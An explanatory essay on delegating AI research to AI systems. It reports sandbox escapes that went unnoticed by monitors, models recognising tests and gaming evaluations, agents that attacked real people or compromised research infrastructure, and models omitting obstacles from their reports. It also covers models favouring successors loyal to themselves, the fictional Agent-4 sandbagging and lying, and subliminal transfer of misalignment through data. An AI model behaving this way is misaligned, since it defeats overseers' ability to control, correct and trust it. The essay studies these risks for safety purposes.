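Developers can also monitor what a model does, typically by having another AI system review its actions and written reasoning and step in before it causes harm, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of the institute's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

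The model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior takes long reasoning or is hard to disguise, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

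In May, the institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI systems might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

### Models that suspect a test

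The same December research from AISI reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed this, and it doesn't cover ordinary use. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Good test results are hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. The older Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Some of the drop may have come from the model recognizing the test rather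 than from better conduct, and we can't tell how much from the scores alone. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behavior harder to predict.

Tests can also make a model look less careful than it is in real work. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how they were being judged followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. One possible reason is that a model takes less care when it believes nothing is at stake.

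During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So asking a model what it thinks of an action can't replace a realistic test.

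An AI system's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for self-improvement, because the loop uses test results to choose which changes to keep. If each successor is better at recognising tests, people will learn less from the same score with each new generation.

### Proofs that a machine can check

People can sometimes trust a result that they don't understand. Jake Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that others could check. The strictest check uses a formal language such as Lean. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a fairly small program checks that each one follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. People still need to make sure that the theorem and its definitions are stated as intended. They don't need to follow the proof or trust its author, so they could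 rely on a valid proof even if a misaligned AI system wrote it.

Checking a proof in Lean can establish beyond reasonable doubt that a theorem holds, yet leave people with little understanding of why. The theorem is still true, however poorly people understand it.

Nobody has a comparable checker for the claim that an AI system is safe. Someone would first have to state the claim as a theorem. "The system never causes serious harm" would need a formal definition of harm and a mathematical description of the world in which the system acts, including the people who use it. The proof would then have to cover how billions of weights respond to every possible input, the obstacle that ruled out the Gödel machine for present AI systems. A safe system may also become unsafe after someone connects it to a new tool.

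Engineers can prove narrower things, for example that a small program never writes to files outside one folder. Such proofs could help contain an AI system, but they wouldn't show what it would do with the access it has.

Taylor, who runs an AI company and helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre, uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the growing gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check. In the same summer as OpenAI's proofs, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had hacked outside computers during tests. Taylor proposes public, standard testing tools that include formal checks. These would make tests easier to compare, but people would still have to rely on testing to answer most safety questions.

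### Whether AI could supply the understanding

AI systems that speed up research could also help people understand its results faster. They could run interpretability experiments, explain new designs in plain language and look for situations where a model misbehaves. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI could accelerate safety research, and there is some evidence that it already does.

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little guidance. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude had found a fix for the failure and explained its cause, and people could check the explanation by switching the option on and off.

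Anthropic's small-scale supervision experiment, in which Claude agents far outdid two human researchers, also concerned an oversight problem. OpenAI uses AI agents as adversarial auditors to search for misbehavior that fixed tests and ordinary use don't reveal. Their findings depend on their methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the same faults occur in practice.

The first two successes could each be checked, the crashing jobs with a switch and the supervision experiment with a score. An explanation of how a large model reaches its decisions has no such ready-made check, so people could accept a convincing but false one. Current models are also not fully reliable sources. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they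 reported on their work.

Chan and colleagues regard the reliable use of AI for oversight as a still unsolved problem. AISI goes further in its letter, writing that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

AISI warns that faster AI progress could also outrun people's ability to measure what systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. If AI made interpretability research 10 times faster but redesign 20 times faster, people would know more than they do now but still fall further behind in understanding the latest systems.

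Researchers could test the hopeful view directly. They could give one group of people an AI-written explanation of a new model and another group only its test scores, then ask both to predict what the model would do in situations that neither the people nor the AI that wrote the explanation had seen. If the explanations led to clearly better predictions, and kept doing so over several generations of models, that would be good reason to think people's understanding could keep up.

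## How a system's faults could pass to its successors

When people decide how to build each new AI system, they have a chance to correct the faults of the last one. Under full delegation, the old system makes those decisions. It picks the training data, writes the tests that a candidate successor must pass, and sets the training target, the measure of success that training pushes the model towards. A fault in the old system could therefore affect all the tools that developers would normally use to remove it.

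AI agents at several companies acted outside their instructions in 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that the first system in a chain has no faults. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

An AI system can pass faults to its successor by accident or on purpose. In *accidental drift*, training gives the successor slightly different goals from its predecessor's, although neither people nor the old system wanted the change. A flaw can also pass through training data written by the old system, if the new system learns more from that text than the text appears to contain. Or the old system may deliberately shape its successor to share its own goals instead of the ones people asked for. Good tests could catch a lot of drift, but they offer much less protection against deliberate shaping if the old system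 writes them.

### Fifty successions

Suppose that each new system has a 99% chance of keeping the goals people intended, and that each succession is independent of the others. The probability that the goals survive fifty successions is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

A process that works 99 times out of 100 would still fail at least once in fifty successions about 40% of the time. Those fifty successions would take more than 12 years if each required a three-month training run, but less than three weeks if each changed only the harness and took eight hours, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

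The 99% figure is invented, and real goals could shift by degrees instead of being either kept or lost. But the example shows how much checking could help. Suppose an outside check catches nine out of ten faults and developers repair those. The chance of an uncorrected fault falls from 1% to 0.1% per succession, and the goals survive all fifty successions with probability 0.999^50, or about 0.95. A second check that catches nine-tenths of the faults the first missed would raise this to more than 0.99.

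These gains depend on the checks having different weaknesses. If both checkers are AI systems trained on the same data, the second may miss the same faults as the first, in which case the probability stays at 0.95. If the checkers also share the blind spot that caused the faults, they may catch nothing, and the probability falls back to 0.61. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that each round of revision may also reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if it uses outputs the evaluator selected earlier.

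The successions could also be correlated. In the extreme case, a single training method preserves goals either every time or never. If there is a 99% chance that the method works, the goals have a 99% chance of surviving all fifty successions. Correlation between faults therefore doesn't always make the chain less reliable, but a fault is always more dangerous when it also makes the check that should catch it more likely to fail.

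### Preserving goals and trusting a successor

So far, the example treats a succession as a copy that sometimes goes wrong. But a capable system might try to prevent such mistakes. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-directed system would tend to preserve its goals, whatever they were. Suppose a system's only goal is to eradicate malaria, and it could change itself to care only about chess. It would judge the change by its present goal, and since it would stop working on malaria afterwards, it would have a reason to reject the change.

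This tendency would protect both good and bad goals from drift, and would give a system with bad goals a reason to resist people who tried to correct them. The argument assumes that a system has stable goals and acts on them consistently, which is at best partly true of present models. Researchers have proved some results about goal preservation, but *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes these as conditional and limited to idealised agents.

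Even a system that tried to preserve its goals might not know how, because it can't predict everything a cleverer successor will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a requirement called *Vingean reflection*, which is that an agent should be able to trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, without predicting its exact actions. Similarly, a beginner can expect a chess grandmaster to win without foreseeing the moves, but only if the grandmaster is trying to win.

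Researchers looked for agents that would approve successors of the same design, which would in turn approve the next ones. They called these *tiling agents*, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. An obvious approach is to have an agent act only after proving that the action is safe, much as the Gödel machine rewrites itself only after a proof. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, without checking each of its future proofs, the agent must accept that whatever the successor proves is true. But the successor reasons by the same rules, so the agent would have to prove that its own proofs can always be trusted.

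Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents an agent from proving that everything a successor with the same rules of reasoning can prove is true. The theorem applies to any formal system strong enough to do basic arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a system can prove that a given statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "1 = 2". The agent could still trust a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the one before.

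Trusting a successor without any reason causes a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. An agent may put off a task because its future self can do it, and the future self may put it off for the same reason, so nobody ever does it.

There are partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) constructs a chain in which each agent has permission to activate the next, and all reason within the same formal system. That system is nonstandard, and according to the paper, the problem as then posed probably has no standard solution. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two alternatives that avoid this. According to *Embedded Agency*, results on Vingean reflection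 as of 2019 covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as looking for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

The obstacle doesn't prevent today's AI systems from building successors, because developers accept changes based on test results. But tests can't cover every situation, and the theory doesn't yet provide a stronger guarantee that would work for large models. It is also unknown whether safeguards would last through many updates if the systems could change the improvement method itself.

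### Traits hidden in training data

The evidence that flaws can pass through data is more direct. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment in five steps.

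1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train another model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

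The student may now favour cats, although it was given only numbers. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists for each animal and a student from Alibaba's Qwen family. With the model's usual instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50% in the best setting they tried for that animal. They found no effect for dolphins.

A fondness for wolves is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also found that students could inherit misalignment from numbers, computer code or written reasoning produced by a misaligned teacher. A filter for harmful content would find nothing to remove from a list of numbers. This matters for self-improvement because companies already train models on text written by other models.

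In the original experiments, the trait passed only if teacher and student shared a base model, and so began with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why this could matter. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it produces. In a student with the same internal structure, those changes can correspond to the same preference, while in a different model they may correspond to something else. If this were the full explanation, the danger would be much greater for a modified copy than for a successor trained from scratch.

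Later experiments weakened this reassurance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward an animal with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. Among those students, the median gain over a matched control was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of only 0.8 points. That 19% is still far more than chance would explain, and one student gained 61 points. The effect also passed between models of different sizes and architectures.

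Sharing a base model made no consistent difference in experiments with *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own practice text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. However, some of the signal was easier to explain than in the number experiments, because the teacher's probabilities covered animal names even where the text contained none. In a variant of the method, leaving those names out of the training sharply reduced the effect.

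Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of *LoRA*, a training method that uses less compute because it keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a small adjustment to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Without a system prompt, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in at most 13% of answers. But Tang and colleagues found that a trait could pass when they trained all the weights of a small model. Most of their detailed tests used preferences for animals and models with only 160 million weights, so they are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in a leading company's systems.

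Other follow-ups studied more consequential traits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers misaligned by training them on bad answers about medicine, finance or sport, then trained students that shared the teachers' base model. Misalignment passed to the students even when they wrote all the training text and the teachers only scored the tokens. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's word continuations and some ordinary question-and-answer data picked up part of a mathematical skill it had never practised. The student scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92, and a simple formula scored 0.27.

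Research also suggests two possible defences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which the transfer depended on a small set of tokens, where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Hiding those tokens from the student removed most of the effect. But to find them, developers need some idea of which traits to compare, and they may not know what is wrong with a new system. Askin and colleagues report that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned model's alignment, which is a more general remedy. This is a good reason to keep an older, trusted system available, separate from the chain.

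### Agents that rewrite themselves

Faults can also appear without training any weights. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants worked with a fictional person's emails, finances and health records. They first did ordinary tasks, received feedback and changed themselves in response. The researchers then froze the assistants, gave them new tasks, all of which they could complete safely, and compared them with assistants that had never changed themselves.

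In one example, an assistant adopted a rule that was useful for an early task, then applied it too broadly and disclosed access information that nobody needed. The unchanged assistant kept the information private. In all but one comparison, the self-modifying assistants completed more tasks, but they also had safety failures that the unchanged ones did not. Das and colleagues had revised the tasks until such failures appeared, so the study shows that ordinary self-improvement can cause harm without an attacker, but not how often it would.

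In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts in 54 runs, with more reassuring results. Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, adopt it, and either continue or stop. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred as stated values in all six models, and remained in one GPT-4o run that Stroganov extended to more than 100 versions.

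This is weak evidence that values would survive real successions. Stroganov measured what the prompts stated, not how the models behaved. The same model, with the same weights, also wrote every version in a run, so it could keep returning to values it already had. The models varied in how well they judged their own changes. GPT-4o adopted more than 96% of its drafts and once praised a "remarkable evolution" in a version that mainly replaced headings and adjectives, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded".

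### Successors shaped on purpose

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, studied whether a model would deliberately pass itself on. They trained copies of five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the program currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The training examples expressed no wishes or intentions.

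They then described a model that had developed a much more capable successor and was about to be retired. The model could set up the successor to follow the human operator, to continue the model itself, or to put the model's instructions above the operator's. The original models chose the operator in 96% of answers. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46%, and chose to have the successor continue them about as often. Those trained to identify with their weights or the running program, which the successor would not share, still chose the operator about 85% of the time.

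In another scenario, the model was the last holder of whatever it identified with. When Hao and Ho asked the original models about their preferences, the models chose to keep them in the successor in about 98% of answers. This figure should be read with caution because the models did not have the option of letting the operator decide. All the scenarios were hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and no model could act on its answer. Still, the first result suggests that a seemingly harmless description of what a model is could affect how it would treat a successor.

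### Would an AI system refuse to improve itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) argues that self-improvement could be less likely because goals are difficult to pass on. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI system whose goals they can't control, an AI system has the same reason to fear its successor. Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors and does not assume that AI systems have feelings.

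Salib's example is a system trained to make paper clips. During training, bending metal earned rewards, so the system learned to value bending. It then trains a stronger successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first system's values it is a failure and a rival for the metal.

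This is an exaggerated case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with its target in training, instead of the target itself. This has happened in simple AI systems. In one experiment, a system earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect all of them. It kept doing this in a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, even though half the keys were useless.

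The paper-clip system could copy its training target but not the goals it had learned, because those are spread across weights it cannot interpret. Salib adds elsewhere that a system modifying itself would face the same risk. If its values drifted, the new version would have reason to keep the new values and none to change back.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and to learn how to improve themselves before they can align their successors. If that order holds, progress would pause at roughly human level until the AI systems solved alignment, at least if the decision were theirs. People would then have time to solve it first. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* takes the opposite view, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

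The argument is weakest when people order the improvement, as in full delegation. A system trained to follow instructions might comply without considering what a successor would do to its goals. Salib acknowledges that people could improve AI using narrow AI tools that are unaware of their own goals, and calls this a serious danger that the argument does not cover. A company would also probably replace a system that refused with one that complied. In Stroganov's experiment, both Claude models stopped rewriting themselves in every run, but they cited a lack of evidence that further changes would help, not a threat to their goals.

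Whether a system cares about its own survival matters less, because it could be content to be switched off and still object to a successor with different goals. Salib accepts that a system might gladly give way to a successor that shared its highest priorities. Similarly, Hao and Ho's models, when trained to identify with their own preferences, approved their replacement by an identical system in 84% of answers, but by an unrelated one in only 13%. The argument fails for a system with no lasting goals beyond its current task, because a successor would have no such goals to threaten.

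If a system could align its successor with itself, it would lose its reason for restraint. Salib agrees and expects such a system to improve itself as far as it can, but replies that alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI, so people would probably solve it soon as well. However, an AI system with a simple goal might pass on that goal more easily than people could specify everything they care about. Some improvements, such as running the same weights on faster chips, might also leave the system's goals almost unchanged, and Salib considers these relatively low-risk.

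Salib has given a good reason why an AI system with lasting goals of its own might hesitate to redesign itself, but that hesitation wouldn't necessarily keep people in control. Salib suggests that such systems might also try to stop people from building stronger AI, for example by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data. People might welcome the pause, but they would already have lost control of their research.

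### Anthropic's two outcomes

Anthropic says that a chain of successors might find better alignment methods, or stop if it couldn't, but that today's rare faults might instead compound, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

The fifty-succession example can represent both outcomes if the chance of a fault changes between generations. Suppose the chance starts at 1% again. If better methods reduce it by a twentieth with each generation, the intended goals survive all fifty successions with probability 0.83. If it grows by a twentieth each time, that probability is 0.12.

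These two chains would look similar at first. After five successions, the chance of a fault would be about 0.8% in the first and 1.3% in the second. Developers would need thousands of realistic tests to tell such rates apart reliably, and the tests would have to detect faults that a system might hide. Anthropic acknowledges that people may not manage to build and verify the tools for telling which course they are on.

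## How full delegation differs from people deciding to build each new system

Two companies could build equally capable AI systems in different ways. At one, the staff examine each generation and decide whether to build the next. At the other, they decide once, at the start, and then leave the work to the AI systems. If both take the same amount of time, it isn't obvious that the second company has done anything more dangerous. Some dangers of recursive self-improvement come from any fast progress, while others arise only when nobody has to approve the next step.

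### Three ways to build a successor

Until recently, companies built AI through *human-led development*, in which people did the research and their software only followed instructions. The leading companies now use *AI-assisted development*, in which AI systems do much of the work but people set the direction and decide which systems to build. Under full delegation, people set only the goal.

| | Human-led development | AI-assisted development | Full delegation |
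|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | Researchers and managers | People, often from options that AI systems suggest | AI systems |
| Review points | Throughout the work, and before large training runs and releases | Before large training runs and releases, with AI systems checking most daily work | None after the start |
| Time per generation | Usually months | Usually months, with AI shortening some steps | Hours to months, with no wait for people |
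| Who understands the change | The people who made it, at least in part | Anyone who has studied the AI systems' work | Possibly nobody |
| How many people must agree | Many, because the work needs their labour | Fewer | Whoever can start the process |
| How easily people can stop it | It stops when they stop working | They can switch off the agents and continue more slowly | Somebody has to notice a problem and intervene |

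Perhaps the most basic difference is that under full delegation, development continues if people do nothing. If the staff of a human-led company can't agree on whether the next system would be safe, they can leave it unbuilt. If they had fully delegated the work, someone would have to act to stop the AI from building it.

People can still stop AI-assisted research. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while some other research continued. In August, the company put extra restrictions on its Astra model. Within a week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A company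 can evidently halt work on one system quite quickly, but halting progress in general would be harder because researchers soon find other uses for expensive chips.

Stopping an AI system also takes time, even when people are watching it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI. The company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company ended the run two and a half hours after that. This would be a fast response in most workplaces, but it took nearly a third of the time that the Darwin Gödel Machine needed for a whole round of self-modification.

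A human-led company also depends on the cooperation of many people, any of whom can object, resign or tell outsiders what is happening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that as companies need fewer researchers, fewer people could end up controlling AI development, with less oversight by society. Full delegation is the extreme case, because it needs the agreement only of those who can start the process.

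### When a two-month review no longer fits

Suppose a company produces a new system every six months. Reviewers take two months to examine each one while their colleagues begin work on the next. The reviewers finish about four months before the next system is ready, so if they find a serious fault, the company can still correct it before then.

Now suppose that AI systems run the loop and each cycle takes 75% as long as the one before. The length of cycle *n*, in months, is

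6 × 0.75^(*n*−1)

The fifth cycle takes 1.9 months and the tenth takes about two weeks. All ten take less than 23 months.

From the fifth cycle on, each new system is ready before the reviewers have finished with its predecessor. Hiring more reviewers doesn't solve this. Even if a separate team starts reviewing each system the day it is finished, the tenth will exist before the review of the seventh is done. If the reviewers then find a serious fault in the seventh, it will already have built the eighth, which led to the ninth and tenth.

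The company could pause for two months after every cycle. Ten cycles would then take 43 months instead of 23, which is still faster than the 60 months they would take at the human pace. But by the tenth cycle, the AI systems would be waiting more than 80% of the time. This already happens on a smaller scale. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude's working sessions consist of "around 80% idly waiting for human input". They point out that by Amdahl's law, removing each remaining human step brings a larger gain than removing the one before. The pressure to drop a review is therefore greatest when only one is left.

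Reviews could also get faster. If each took 75% as long as the one before, every review would fit in the time available, and the tenth would take less than five days. People can't keep reading and thinking faster at that rate, so the company could keep its review points only by delegating more and more of the reviewing to AI systems.

The 75% figure is only an assumption, and the problem may not arise for every kind of change. If each generation needed a new three-month training run, a two-month review would always finish before the next generation was ready. The problem is greatest for quicker changes, such as those to the harness or post-training. For these, a company could review only every tenth version, but reviewers would then have to understand ten sets of changes at once.

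### Which dangers come from speed

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. He uses the term broadly, so they may not be reasons to fear full delegation in particular. One test for each reason is whether equally fast progress led by people would have the same effect.

One reason is that faster research may speed up the sources of risk more than the safeguards. Ord's examples of safeguards are technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Fast human-led progress would strain most of these just as much. A law that takes two years to pass will be equally late whether people or AI systems did the research. The exception is deliberation inside the company, because when people have to approve each step, they must deliberate at least a little before the work can go on, even if they rush.

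Ord's best reason for treating full delegation as a separate danger is that a single misaligned AI system could deliberately corrupt all later ones. People working without AI could hardly do this by accident, and a human saboteur would have to get past colleagues again with every generation. AI-assisted development is already somewhat exposed. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the danger does not depend on reaching full recursive self-improvement, and they cite a May 2026 METR report, which judged that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". Full delegation would greatly increase the exposure, because no person would have to approve the successor that a misaligned system had built. Slowing the loop down would not remove the danger, since a system that spent a year on each generation could still corrupt the next one if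 nobody checked.

His third reason is that larger jumps in capability between releases would leave society unable to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. The size of these jumps depends on how fast a company's research moves and how often it releases what it has built. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. If research ran ten times faster, those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace, whoever did the research. A company can also create a large jump by keeping its best models to itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

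The last reason is that a leading company's advantage over its rivals would widen. Any speed-up that rivals can't copy has this effect, but human-led research tends to leak. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that companies could keep a lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries. Automated researchers don't leave for a competitor, so delegation would stop leaks through job changes. But it would make theft more valuable, because a thief who stole an automated researcher's weights would also have much of the company's research workforce.

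### The vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known story about an explicit choice of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox write on the Effective Altruism Forum that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Together they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and the human staff can barely follow. Agent-4 is due to design its successor, Agent-5, and secretly plans to make it loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

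The company's safety researchers find several odd signs, though each could have an innocent explanation. For example, when they add random noise to Agent-4, it does better on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4 and go back to an older system, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

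An employee leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that the whole project now depends on it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while the work continues at almost full speed. Readers then choose between two endings.

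In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company's quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own interests. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then questions isolated copies about their past research and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and builds a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. That system speeds up research by a factor of about 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

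Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although they think slowing down is the better of the two choices. The story is fiction and can't show that either outcome is likely, but it does show how late an explicit choice might come. The committee gets to vote only because somebody leaked a memo. By then OpenBrain has already handed Agent-4 most of its research and its computer security, so the committee is voting on whether to take that work back.

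The committee is also a human review point, and it exists in both endings. In one, people look at the evidence, hear both sides and approve the system that later betrays them. Keeping people in charge of the decision helps only if they have good enough evidence and feel able to say no.

### The objection that there is no single moment

Real companies may never hold such a vote. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball argues that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, is in an important sense already happening, and will take place almost entirely out of public view. A company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues complained of an "all or nothing view", in which somebody one day tries self-improvement and gets it working, when the change seemed much more gradual to them. If so, companies might never face what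 Kaplan called "the biggest decision" as a distinct choice.

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a slow increase in AI's usefulness for AI research more likely than a sudden runaway. A slow increase could be safer because it could give people a chance to intervene before systems become dangerous, but they would have to notice the change. Ball compares the public to a bystander who sees one car go by at 200 miles per hour and another, a few minutes later, at 300. The bystander may see only two very fast cars, even though the difference is enormous for anyone inside them.

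Pistillo and colleagues offer a more useful way to follow a gradual change, by separating three things that a company can delegate:

- *Work*, such as writing code and preparing training data. They judge that leading companies are close to delegating all of this.
- *Review* of what AI agents do. AI systems already handle most of it, and people look at a small selection of the cases that these systems flag.
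- *Decisions*, such as which questions to investigate, whether to start an expensive training run and whether to deploy a model. This is the least advanced part, and people still make the most consequential choices.

A company could hand nearly all the work to AI systems and still be far from full delegation if people kept making the decisions. Company-wide averages can also understate delegation, because AI systems might lead every task in one line of research, forming a closed loop there, while people remained involved in most of the company's other work.

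Pistillo and colleagues sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. In their summary, they treat the 26% of Anthropic's research work that Claude "leads" as a sign that decisions about safety and deployment are increasingly passing to AI. But on Anthropic's scale, people still supervise and redirect the work that AI leads, and approve the results.

Even without a single moment of choice, full delegation requires specific permissions. Agents must be able to use large amounts of compute without asking, start a major training run and put a successor to work. Somebody has to grant each of these or fail to prevent it. Ball's objection therefore means that people should look for the decision in these permissions. A company could also grant them one at a time, each for a sensible reason, without anybody agreeing to full delegation, which is a danger that the picture of a button leaves out.

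Thickstun raises a related objection, that models have helped to build other models for years. He adds in the Los Angeles Times article that prominent researchers' experiments with models that train and improve new systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. The companies also describe present practice as a kind of self-improvement. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) notes OpenAI's claim that its GPT-5.3-Codex model, released that February, helped to engineer itself. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see such uses of AI as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see them as ordinary tools in research that people still direct.

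Thickstun is right that the loosest kind of recursive self-improvement is old and has so far been manageable. But during that time, people chose what to try and decided which systems to build. Their experience is good evidence about AI assistance, but little evidence about what would happen if people stopped making those decisions.

### Approving work that nobody has read

Human developers don't fully understand the systems they build either, and a person who approves a model may have little idea how it reaches its answers. But when people design a change, they usually know what they altered, why they expected it to help and how to undo it, which helps when something goes wrong.

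AI-assisted development is already eroding this advantage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under a pseudonym, wrote that there was no real choice but to have one copy of Astra read what another had produced. This researcher thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

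Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer on code from automated accounts. Better code could partly explain the drop in comments, but the drop also fits the researchers' own descriptions.

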